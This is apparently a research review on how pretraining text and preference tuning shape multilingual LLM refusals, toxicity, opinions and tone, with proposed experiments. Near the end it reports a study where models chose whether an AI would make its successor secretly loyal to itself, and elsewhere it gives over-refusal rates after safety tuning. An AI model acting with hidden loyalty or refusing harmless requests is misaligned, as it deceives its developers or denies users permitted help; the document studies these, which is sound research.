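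*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses pieces of real web text in 17 languages as prompts. Base models can continue these without any special format, so similar prompts would suit research on tone. Two versions of Google's Gemma 7B were tuned on English-only preferences, one from people and the other from AI. The version tuned on AI preferences was less toxic in English but more toxic in the other languages. English preference data can therefore change a model's tone in other languages in ways that English results don't predict.

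None of these studies measured warmth in Hindi and Russian before and after tuning. A researcher could do this for an open model by using paired answers or by asking speakers to rate continuations of the same advice column. Only Anthropic could do it for Claude, because the company has not released Claude's base models.

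## Changing the language of the tuning data while the base model stays fixed

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show that a gap between languages appeared during post-training, but not whether the language of the tuning data caused it. To test that, researchers tune several copies of one base model, each on data in a different language or mix of languages. If one copy refuses more often in Hindi than another, the genre and amount of Hindi pretraining text can't explain the difference, because the copies share the same pretraining.

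Pretraining can still explain why the same tuning works better in French than in Korean, so the most informative comparison is between copies of the base model tuned on data in different languages, with all copies tested in the same language.

### How DPO learns from a pair of answers

Most of these experiments use DPO, which needs no reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, give the quantity that training minimises, which in slightly simpler notation is

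−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y after prompt x. π₀(y | x) is the same probability in the reference model, a frozen copy made before tuning. The positive number β controls how close training keeps the model to that copy, and σ again turns any number into a probability.

At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1, but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1. With the smaller β, the model therefore has to move much further from the copy to reduce the loss by the same amount.

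The formula has no term for language. If every pair is in English, training never directly raises or lowers the probability of a Hindi answer. Hindi answers change only because the same weights produce both languages.

### Suppressing toxic text with English examples

The clearest case of English tuning changing a model's behavior in other languages involves toxic text, such as insults, threats and slurs. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to prefer the non-toxic one. They then tested the models in 17 languages, including Arabic, Korean and Russian. Each model wrote 25 short continuations for each of about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored them. The table gives the share of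 prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before tuning | After English tuning | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

The relative fall was smaller in the four larger models, probably because Li and colleagues trained only added weights in those, less than 2% of the total. The tuning also made all six models' text somewhat less fluent, as measured with another language model.

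In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. To see whether this difference could be predicted, the researchers took 200 English prompts and their translations, and measured how often mGPT's internal representation of a translation (the numbers with which the model encodes it) was closest to that of the matching English prompt. Toxicity fell more in languages where this happened more often. The correlation was 0.73, so this measure accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

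Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. The amount of pretraining text in a language may therefore affect how strongly English-only tuning changes the model's behavior in that language.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, ran a similar experiment on newer models that had already been post-trained. A language's share of Common Crawl predicted the fall in toxicity better than sentence similarity did, except in two Aya models that their developers had deliberately trained on many languages. This is further evidence that transfer depends on the amount of pretraining text in a language, though a language's share of Common Crawl only roughly indicates its share of a particular model's training data.

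The tuning method also affected toxicity. DPO reduced it, but SFT on non-toxic comments increased it, as did SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO dataset. This last result suggests that the tuning data had to include the toxic answers, marked as worse, to reduce toxicity.

Some of the tuned models also stopped responding in the prompt's language. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, continued a German prompt with toxic German before tuning and with harmless text in another language afterwards. A researcher who scored only toxicity would count that as a success, so Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only continuations in the prompt's language. The two Aya models became less toxic without switching languages more often, so language switching can't explain the whole effect.

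### Teaching refusals in one language or in twelve

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran this kind of test on refusals with RefusEU, their preference dataset in 12 European languages. They started from two sizes of Llama 3.1 whose refusal behaviour had been removed, and trained them with DPO on four selections of the data. They classed English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, although even Latvian has far more text online than Igbo. The table gives the share of 1,400 harmful requests in each language that got a harmful answer.

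| Tuning data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All 12 languages equally | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

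The results for the 70B model fit the tuning-coverage explanation. English-only tuning left harmful answers to 9.06% of requests in the lower-resource languages, and balanced tuning left 0.77%. In Slovenian the difference was largest, 19.80% against 1.47%. For the 8B model, English-only tuning did better in these languages, at 3.29% against 5.98%. (The paper's text says that balanced data gave the best result for both sizes, but its table contradicts this for the 8B model.)

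The balanced set was also 12 times as large as the English one, so the 70B model may have improved because it was tuned on Slovenian examples or because it was tuned on more examples. Results from the set with six high-resource languages suggest that both played a part. That set had six times as many examples as the English one and none in the lower-resource languages, yet tuning on it reduced harmful answers in those languages from 9.06% to 5.18%.

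The 8B model's better result with English-only tuning than with balanced tuning may be due to chance. When tuned on the balanced set without its English examples, the model gave 2.89% harmful answers in the lower-resource languages, half as many as with the full balanced set. English examples worked well alone, so adding them is unlikely to have doubled the harmful answers in Polish and Latvian. The three-point gap between these two runs may therefore be ordinary variation in training, and so may the 2.7-point gap between English-only and balanced tuning. The 8.3-point difference in the 70B model is harder to attribute to chance, although the paper gives only one result for each condition.

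Krasnodębska and colleagues also tuned copies of the 8B model on one language each, which keeps the number of examples equal. A simple way to measure transfer from these runs is

transfer = fall in harmful answers after English tuning / fall after tuning in the target language.

A transfer value of 1 means English examples reduced harmful answers as much as the same number of examples in the target language. In French, harmful answers fell from 49.71% to 4.29% after English tuning and to 1.14% after French tuning, so transfer was 0.94. In Latvian, they fell from 53.89% to 6.16% after English tuning and to 8.07% after Latvian tuning, so transfer was 1.04. English examples did better than those in the target language in seven of the 11 other languages. Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. After Latvian tuning, the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests.

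These runs alone suggest that English examples are enough. However, English-only tuning also made the 8B model answer in the wrong language far more often. The share of its replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The safety score doesn't capture this problem, because an English refusal counts as safe even if a Slovak speaker can't read it. The 70B model almost always answered in the right language, so this problem doesn't affect its results.

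Meta had also safety-tuned both models before the experiment. The English examples may have restored refusals that the models had already learned in several languages, which is probably easier than teaching them for the first time. A base model with no safety tuning might show less transfer.

### Why refusals may carry over less well

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, including Shen and colleagues', in which English safety tuning gave limited protection against harmful requests in other languages, even Chinese. Avoiding toxic text is a different task from refusing harmful requests. The model only has to make some words and phrases less likely, and almost any other continuation will do. Many of those words also depend on the same neurons in different languages, so suppressing them in English suppresses them in other languages.

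To refuse a request, a model has to identify what the user wants and then give a different kind of answer. One RefusEU prompt is a request in Slovenian for instructions on filling in a false insurance claim. It contains no offensive words, so a model that had only learned to avoid such words would have no basis for refusing. A model might also be able to explain in Slovenian how insurance claims work, yet fail to connect this request to the English fraud requests it learned to refuse.

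This account is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The toxicity classifier covers only languages with a fair amount of text, while some of the worst failures to refuse were in Hausa and Igbo. Li and colleagues used DPO, while Shen and colleagues used SFT for their English-only test. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that these two methods had opposite effects on toxicity.

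RefusEU applied DPO to refusals in languages with a fair amount of text, and the contrast largely disappeared. English-only tuning cut the 70B model's harmful answers in the lower-resource languages by 87%. This was a larger relative reduction than English tuning achieved for toxicity in five of Li and colleagues' six models. The remaining gap could still matter, since nearly one in ten harmful requests succeeded.

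### Tuning in many languages at once

Neuwinger and colleagues tested the limits of multilingual tuning by applying their template-based safety data to both base models and official tuned models. They ran SFT on harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages, mixed with general instructions, then DPO on pairs of each model's own answers. The table gives average results on their main test set in 60 languages.

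| Model | Harmful answers: official, after SFT, after DPO | Over-refusal: official, after SFT, after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3%, 3.0%, 1.4% | 10.3%, 13.4%, 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5%, 4.3%, 2.9% | 2.7%, 28.4%, 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9%, 1.7%, 2.0% | 4.5%, 14.1%, 5.3% |

SFT achieved most of the reduction in harmful answers but made all three models refuse more harmless requests. DPO reversed much of this increase in refusals, and in Apertus it brought over-refusal below the official model's level, but Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. These over-refusal rates may be overestimates, because the people who checked a sample of the "harmless" prompts agreed with that label only 65% of the time. The tuning also lowered Llama's score on a test of school mathematics from 84.0% to 68.5%.

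Performance improved nearly as much in languages outside the 44 as in those in the training data. This is evidence of cross-lingual transfer from many languages at once. Neuwinger and colleagues did not report a comparison with the same number of English examples, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement depended on having 44 languages.

Aakanksha and colleagues tuned a version of Aya 23 8B on English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Native speakers wrote harmful requests as test prompts and marked each as global (harmful anywhere) or local (tied to a particular culture or history). In one local prompt, written in Filipino, the user asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not get an education.

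Tuning reduced harmful answers by 79.0% in Arabic, 72.4% in Hindi and 32.1% in French. The researchers suggest that their methods help most in languages underrepresented in the starting model's training data. If so, scarce pretraining text did not stop the tuning from working in Hindi and Arabic, though both languages have much more text than Hausa or Igbo. This study also had no English-only condition in its main experiments.

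How well a language's safety data works can also depend on which harms it covers, even when the number of examples is similar. With SFT followed by DPO, training only on local harms reduced harmful answers to global requests by 77.8%, compared with 66.2% for training only on global harms.

GPT-4 and human judges both found that harmful answers fell by roughly half after tuning, but the humans rated about twice as many answers as harmful. In GPT-4's ratings, the share of harmful answers fell from 30.8% for the starting model to 14.4% for the tuned model. In the human ratings, it fell by more percentage points, from 56.7% to 30.5%.

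### Tuning and expressed values

None of these experiments measured opinions or warmth. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied opinions by tuning four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and testing them repeatedly during training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

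SFT changed the models' stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the dataset. The researchers used English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with OpenAI's models, and Alpaca, a set of machine-generated instructions and answers. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.38, and the model reached that level within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Each shift matched the most common stance in its dataset. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

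Preference tuning on two common datasets moved stances much less. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets usually differ in style or length and seldom in position. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so these pairs provide little signal for changing a model's stance. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers argued opposite sides and marked the supportive answer as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. Even the common datasets had some effect. With one of them, a method related to DPO raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27.

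These results suggest that a balanced dataset could still produce different stances in English and Hindi, for instance if the English examples came from real chats and the Hindi ones from a model. Bhatia and colleagues tuned on English data, so they did not test this, and they left the effect of pretraining to later work. No published version of *Value Drifts* appears to vary the language of the tuning data.

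*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* reports the nearest experiment, which used DPO to move two small models to the political left or right. Each training set had 20,000 English examples based on statements from party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The only significant differences between languages were on the welfare state, in one of the models after it was moved to the right.

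If English preferences carry over this well, English-only tuning would not by itself make a model's political stance differ between these languages. But all five languages have plenty of text and share much of their political context, so the result may not hold for Hindi. The result also covers positions on policy, not tone.

Earlier work found more variation. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (*The Echoes of Multilinguality*, 2024) trained small mT5 models on text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, then tested them on 237 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 languages. The training text came from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, with English news for comparison. The amount of text affected the answers more than its language or source did. On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one training language. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the models were trained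 to fill in missing words, without any examples of requests paired with replies.

Released models provide some evidence that post-training shapes their opinions. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares how favourably base and tuned models from seven families treat different countries. In six of the families, the differences in treatment grew during post-training. Models from all three Western developers became less favourable to China, while models from three of the four Chinese developers became more favourable.

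The effect of the prompt's language is less certain. Five of the seven tuned models were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than in English, but this difference was not statistically distinguishable from a trend already present in the base models. The developers used different tuning data and did not vary its language experimentally, so the comparison can't show whether Chinese or English examples caused the shift.

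### How to run the test

A researcher who wants to know whether tuning language causes a gap can combine the better features of these studies:

1. Start every run from the same base model. It should have had no safety tuning, and preferably should not already refuse requests because of chatbot text in its pretraining data.

2. Vary language and quantity separately. With RefusEU's numbers, this takes four training sets:

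   | | 2,889 examples | 34,668 examples |
   |---|---|---|
   | English only | In RefusEU | Not in RefusEU |
   | 12 languages equally | Not in RefusEU (about 241 per language) | In RefusEU |

The difference between the two rows in the same column is the effect of language, and the difference between the two columns in the same row is the effect of quantity. Runs with the same number of examples should also have the same number of training steps.

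3. Make native and translated versions of the examples in each target language, covering the same subjects and calling for the same kind of answer. If the native version works in Hausa and the translated one doesn't, bad translation was the problem. If neither works, the model may know too little Hausa. To estimate the damage from translation separately, the researcher can translate the English examples into Hausa and back, then tune another copy on the result.

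4. Repeat each run with several random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples. Li and colleagues used five for mGPT. A difference between English-only and balanced tuning is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the differences between seeds.

5. Test every copy in all the languages, including some that were in none of the training sets. Count harmful, irrelevant and wrong-language answers separately. To study tone, replace the refusal pairs with warm and blunt answers that give the same advice, tune on English pairs alone, and check whether replies in Hindi and Russian become equally warm.

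6. Measure over-refusal in each language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety tuning on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, in English and five other languages. In most of the other languages, safety tuning made answers less useful than it did in English, and in many cases it also improved safety less.

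## Changing the pretraining text while the tuning stays fixed

To test the genre explanation, researchers need models that differ only in their pretraining text and then go through identical tuning. If the tuned models differ by more than repeated runs of the same training do, the pretraining text caused the difference. Experiments that vary the tuning data can't test this explanation because they start every copy from the same base model.

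### Three ways to vary the pretraining text

Training from scratch gives researchers the most control, because they choose everything the model learns from, but it is also the most expensive method. Myntti and colleagues used about 11,000 GPU hours for each of their 1.7-billion-parameter models. *Alignment Pretraining* reports about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs for each 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the team couldn't afford to repeat its runs with different random seeds.

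Much smaller models make repeated training runs practical. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. They compared how the models related English concepts to each other, and subtracted the average difference between English-only models that varied only in their random seed. The median remaining difference was 0.16 on their scale when both models had seen the same amount of English, and 0.53 when both had trained for the same number of steps. A genre experiment would also have to choose what to match. Models this small are also poor candidates for tuning into assistants.

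Continued pretraining starts from an existing base model and needs far less computation than pretraining from scratch, so researchers can use larger models. Its main weakness is that the model learns from the added text last, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text, so the effect may be larger than if the same text had been mixed in from the start. The base model also keeps whatever it learned from its original data, which the researchers did not choose.

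Comparing existing models takes few resources, but it can't isolate a cause. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that such models differ in their data, computing budgets, architectures and random seeds. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* adds that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies. If YandexGPT, a Russian model, answers a political question differently from Claude, any of these differences could be the reason.

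### An experiment with Chinese state media

The published experiment that comes closest to testing the genre explanation used continued pretraining. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied text that the Chinese state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

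They first looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, by comparing sequences of five words. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, overlapped enough to suggest copying. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so an audit based on web addresses, like the one that put state media at 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, would miss most such copies.

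To find out what this text does to a model, Waight and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles scripted by the government
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with pages that resembled the state's text removed

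They saved a version of the model after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000. Each version then went through the same SFT on 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English. The original Llama 2 also went through this SFT and served as the baseline, and none of the models received preference tuning.

The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether that version's answer or the baseline's was more favourable to China. After further training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so.

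The 80% figure is how often answers were more favourable, not by how much, but some of the differences were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline and the model trained on general web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread most to Japanese and less to Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. English answers also became somewhat more favourable. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China. The added text therefore created a difference between languages even though every version had the same tuning.

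When Waight and colleagues translated the 6,706 tuning examples into Chinese and repeated the experiment, all three sets of documents had a weaker effect. This fits the idea that tuning in a language can partly override what a model learned from its pretraining text. The experiment is weak evidence that the effect would survive commercial post-training, which is far more extensive than this SFT.

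Because Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text, it may have been unusually easy to influence. However, the main pattern also appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Looking for the same effect in commercial models

Waight and colleagues could not change the training data of commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. Nine research assistants read GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China, each asked in both Chinese and English. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants couldn't tell the original language. On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

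The gap was larger in more capable models. An AI judge picked the answer to the Chinese question 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, both from 2024. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party.

Commercial models had probably seen the state's text in training. When given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from that text, they completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. This doesn't prove the text caused the favourable answers. Chinese web pages without state text had also made Llama 2 more favourable to China, so ordinary Chinese writing could explain part of the gap. Post-training could also explain some of it.

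Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China by asking four commercial models about the leaders and institutions of 37 countries, in English and in each country's national language. Each country was home to at least 70% of that language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its own language tended to be compared with those in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or less so.

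A warmer tone in some languages, such as Claude's in Hindi, is unlikely to explain the relationship with press freedom. If it did, models should also be more positive about other countries in those languages, but the relationship generally disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages. However, press freedom goes along with many other differences between countries, and an audit of finished models can't separate their effects.

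Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on current models. Across 38 countries, press freedom had a correlation of −0.89 with how much more favourable the local-language answers were. Every current model tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also completed more of the state's phrases than the older models had.

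Of the nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China in both languages. Its English answers included phrases typical of Chinese state media. Either the developer's choice of pretraining text or the model's post-training could explain this, and the comparison can't show which.

### Why this is not evidence about genre

Waight and colleagues' experiment shows that pretraining text can lead a model to express different values in different languages even when the tuning is the same. The difference came from the text's positions on China's government. The scripted and unscripted articles both came from newspapers and had similar topics and lengths, so genre can't explain why the scripted ones had a stronger effect. The general web pages differed from the news in genre, but also in topic and authorship. Waight and colleagues did not measure warmth or caution.

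The size of the effect may not carry over to genre either. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats key ideas in consistent wording, and publishes in a language that has little other training text. Personal blogs may share a friendly tone, but bloggers don't coordinate their wording, so a model might need more text to pick up the tone of a genre than to pick up a government's slogans. However, a friendly tone can run through a whole blog post, while a slogan may appear only once. No one has measured whether a model learns the tone or the slogans faster.

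### Training on one genre at a time

Myntti and colleagues varied genre directly. They sorted English web pages with a genre classifier and trained 12 models from scratch, each on one kind of text, such as instructions, opinion, song lyrics or news. They also trained models on mixtures of genres. They trained each model on up to 100 billion tokens, repeating some text where a genre had too little, and then evaluated it on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

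Genre had a large effect on the scores. The model trained on instructions was one of the best at completing sentences and reasoning about physical objects, but one of the worst on tests of general knowledge. The model trained on narrative did well on questions about social situations but badly on science. The model trained on news was one of the weakest overall, while the one trained on opinion pieces, which include reviews and sermons, was the fourth best. A model trained on a mixture of instructions, descriptions and opinion did better than one trained on FineWeb, the general web corpus.

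None of these tests measures how a model treats people. A model that can choose the right answer about why someone is upset might still respond to that person coldly. The models also had no post-training, and all the text was in English.

Even the differences in ability may not come from genre alone, because the researchers did not match topics across genres. They suggest, for example, that news helped with some knowledge questions because both cover politics and business. Vocabulary may matter too. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different English corpora and found that a model did better on a test when the word frequencies in its training text were closer to those in the test. They found the same pattern when they selected documents from a single corpus for their similarity to a group of tests. A model trained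 on instructions may therefore be good at questions about physical objects partly because manuals use the same words as the questions.

### Whether pretraining effects survive tuning

*Alignment Pretraining* is a stronger test than the state media study of whether pretraining effects survive tuning, because its tuning was much more extensive. The researchers trained four English models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then tuned all four with SFT on the same 2.15 million conversations and DPO on the same 270,000 preference pairs.

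The test offered each model a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Before tuning, the models chose the bad action at very different rates:

| Pretraining text | Bad choices before tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% |
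| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

The benefit of adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training text largely persisted after tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the tuned model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with the extra documents.

Before tuning, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did worse than the one trained on ordinary text, but after tuning it did better. The paper suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct through tuning. A researcher who finds that a base model is warmer in Hindi therefore can't assume that the tuned model will be too.

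The benefit may have survived partly because the tuning didn't cover the behaviour being tested. Most of the safety examples were about harmful requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Similarly, if tuning in Hindi teaches a model which requests to refuse but contains few examples of giving advice, the model may keep the tone it learned in pretraining.

The study also suggests that continued pretraining can be a reasonable substitute for training from scratch. The team took the base model trained on ordinary text and continued its pretraining on 1 billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After tuning, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining, and it used only about a tenth as much synthetic text. Before tuning, adding the documents late had a larger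 effect than including them throughout, so results from base models alone may exaggerate the effect.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar projects. Li et al. (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model that follows its developer's specification, to help the models generalise from one rule to the rest. Late in pretraining, Cho et al. (2026) added documents describing desired principles, to help later alignment training generalise. Liu and colleagues cite this kind of work as evidence that training text used before post-training can make a model's good behaviour more robust.

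All these projects changed the content of the text, not its genre. *Alignment Pretraining* used synthetic news articles, research papers, science fiction and other genres both for documents in which the AI behaved well and for those in which it behaved badly. The projects show that pretraining can have lasting effects on behaviour, but they don't show that genre does.

### The missing experiment

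No published study appears to have varied the genre of the pretraining text within a non-English language, applied the same tuning to each model and then measured tone or values. Choenni and colleagues' comparison of text from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran came closest, but those sources differ in content as well as genre, and the models were not tuned as assistants.

A better test could be to continue pretraining one base model on two mixtures of text, a conversational one of personal blogs and forum discussions and an expository one of manuals and encyclopedia articles. In each language, both mixtures should have the same number of tokens and the same share of each topic, such as health, money or farming. Matching the topics should be feasible because topic and format overlap little in English web text, though researchers would have to check whether this also holds in Hindi and Russian.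 Speakers of each language should also check a sample of the genre labels.

The researchers would then train four copies of the model:

| Copy | Hindi text | Russian text | Expected result if only genre matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Conversational | Conversational | Equally warm |
| B | Conversational | Expository | Warmer in Hindi |
| C | Expository | Conversational | Warmer in Russian |
| D | Expository | Expository | Equally warm |

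All four copies would go through the same tuning, with matching examples in Hindi and Russian. Speakers of each language would then rate the warmth of the copies' replies to the same requests for advice. For each copy, the gap is its average warmth in Hindi minus its average warmth in Russian. Copies B and C are enough to separate the effect of genre from other differences between the languages:

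genre effect = (gap in B − gap in C) / 2

remaining language difference = (gap in B + gap in C) / 2

If the gap is 0.5 in copy B and −0.3 in copy C, the genre effect is 0.4 and the remaining language difference is 0.1. If genre had no effect, both copies would have the same gap.

A bias that raises all Hindi scores equally, such as one caused by polite forms, cancels out of the genre effect, as it does in the before-and-after comparison. It would still be part of the remaining difference between languages.

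The genre of the text in one language could also affect tone in another, since the scripted Chinese news changed answers in Japanese and English. Researchers can test this with copies A and D. Copies A and B have the same Hindi text, so if A is warmer in Hindi, its conversational Russian text is probably the reason.

If the four copies behave alike, genre may not matter, or the added text may have been too little to change the model. To tell these apart, the researchers could train another copy on text that takes a strong political position, as Waight and colleagues did. If that text changed the model's answers, it would be more convincing that genre does not affect tone.

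The researchers should test the copies both before and after tuning, measuring their warmth and how often they refuse harmful and harmless requests. If a difference in tone disappears after tuning, then genre affects base models but probably not the assistants people use. If the difference remains, then genre can make an assistant warmer in one language than in another. Showing that genre explains Claude's warmth in Hindi would also require knowing the mix of genres in Claude's training data.

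The experiment would take fairly little compute. At the rate reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, continuing the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens would take roughly 36 H100 hours. Training the four copies with three random seeds each would take about 430 hours before tuning, compared with 20,000 for a single model trained from scratch.

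## Crossing pretraining text with tuning data in one experiment

Changing only the tuning data shows its effect on one base model, while changing only the pretraining text shows its effect under one kind of tuning. Neither result necessarily holds for other combinations of pretraining text and tuning data. For instance, Hindi safety examples might do little for a model whose Hindi pretraining text was mostly scripture, but work well for a model whose Hindi text included forum discussions. When the effect of one factor depends on another like this, statisticians say the two interact.

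An interaction can even reverse a result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models from scratch, some on clean web text alone and others on clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive language. The table gives the toxicity of the models' writing on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pretraining text | Before tuning | After DPO |
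|---|---|---|
| Clean web text | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| Clean web text plus 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 27.5 |

The forum posts raised toxicity by 8.1 points before tuning and lowered it by 11.4 points after DPO. Comparing only the base models would have suggested that the posts did harm, and trying DPO only on the clean model would have suggested that DPO barely reduces toxicity. Both mistakes are visible only because the experiment used a two-by-two design, which covers all four combinations of data and tuning.

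Interactions can also appear only late in post-training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, continued pretraining six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on a different kind of text, then gave them all the same SFT and DPO. After SFT, the copy trained on web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy trained on text about safety refused 88.2%, so the text seemed to make no difference. DPO on data that rewarded helpfulness then reduced refusals as a side effect, by 32.2 points in the web-text copy but only 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Mathematical text and prose about how AI should behave gave little or no such protection. Experiments on genre should therefore test models after each stage of tuning.

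### Cross-tuning two models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a two-by-two design to find out where models get their cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. They took two pretrained models that originally had different tuning datasets and tuned each model on each dataset separately, a method they call cross-tuning.

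The models were OLMo 7B and Google's older T5 11B. OLMo's dataset, Tulu 2, consists of conversations between users and assistants. T5's dataset, Flan, consists of more than 1,000 language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu 2. They ran SFT with three random seeds for each of the four model-dataset pairs, which gave 12 models.

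They then scored every model on 32 biases, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked each model what share of a company's testing equipment to assign to a new project. In a second version of the prompt, they first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. A model got a positive score if it gave a higher share in the second version.

Each model ended up with a list of 32 scores. The question was whether these lists were more alike among models with the same pretraining or among models with the same tuning data. One measure of this is the silhouette score. If a model's average distance from the others in its own group is a, and its average distance from the other group is b, its silhouette is

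s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all models is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The researchers calculated it with the 32 bias scores and again with 6,000 finer-grained scores, one for each test scenario.

| Models grouped by | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
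| Random groups | 0.014 | 0.006 |

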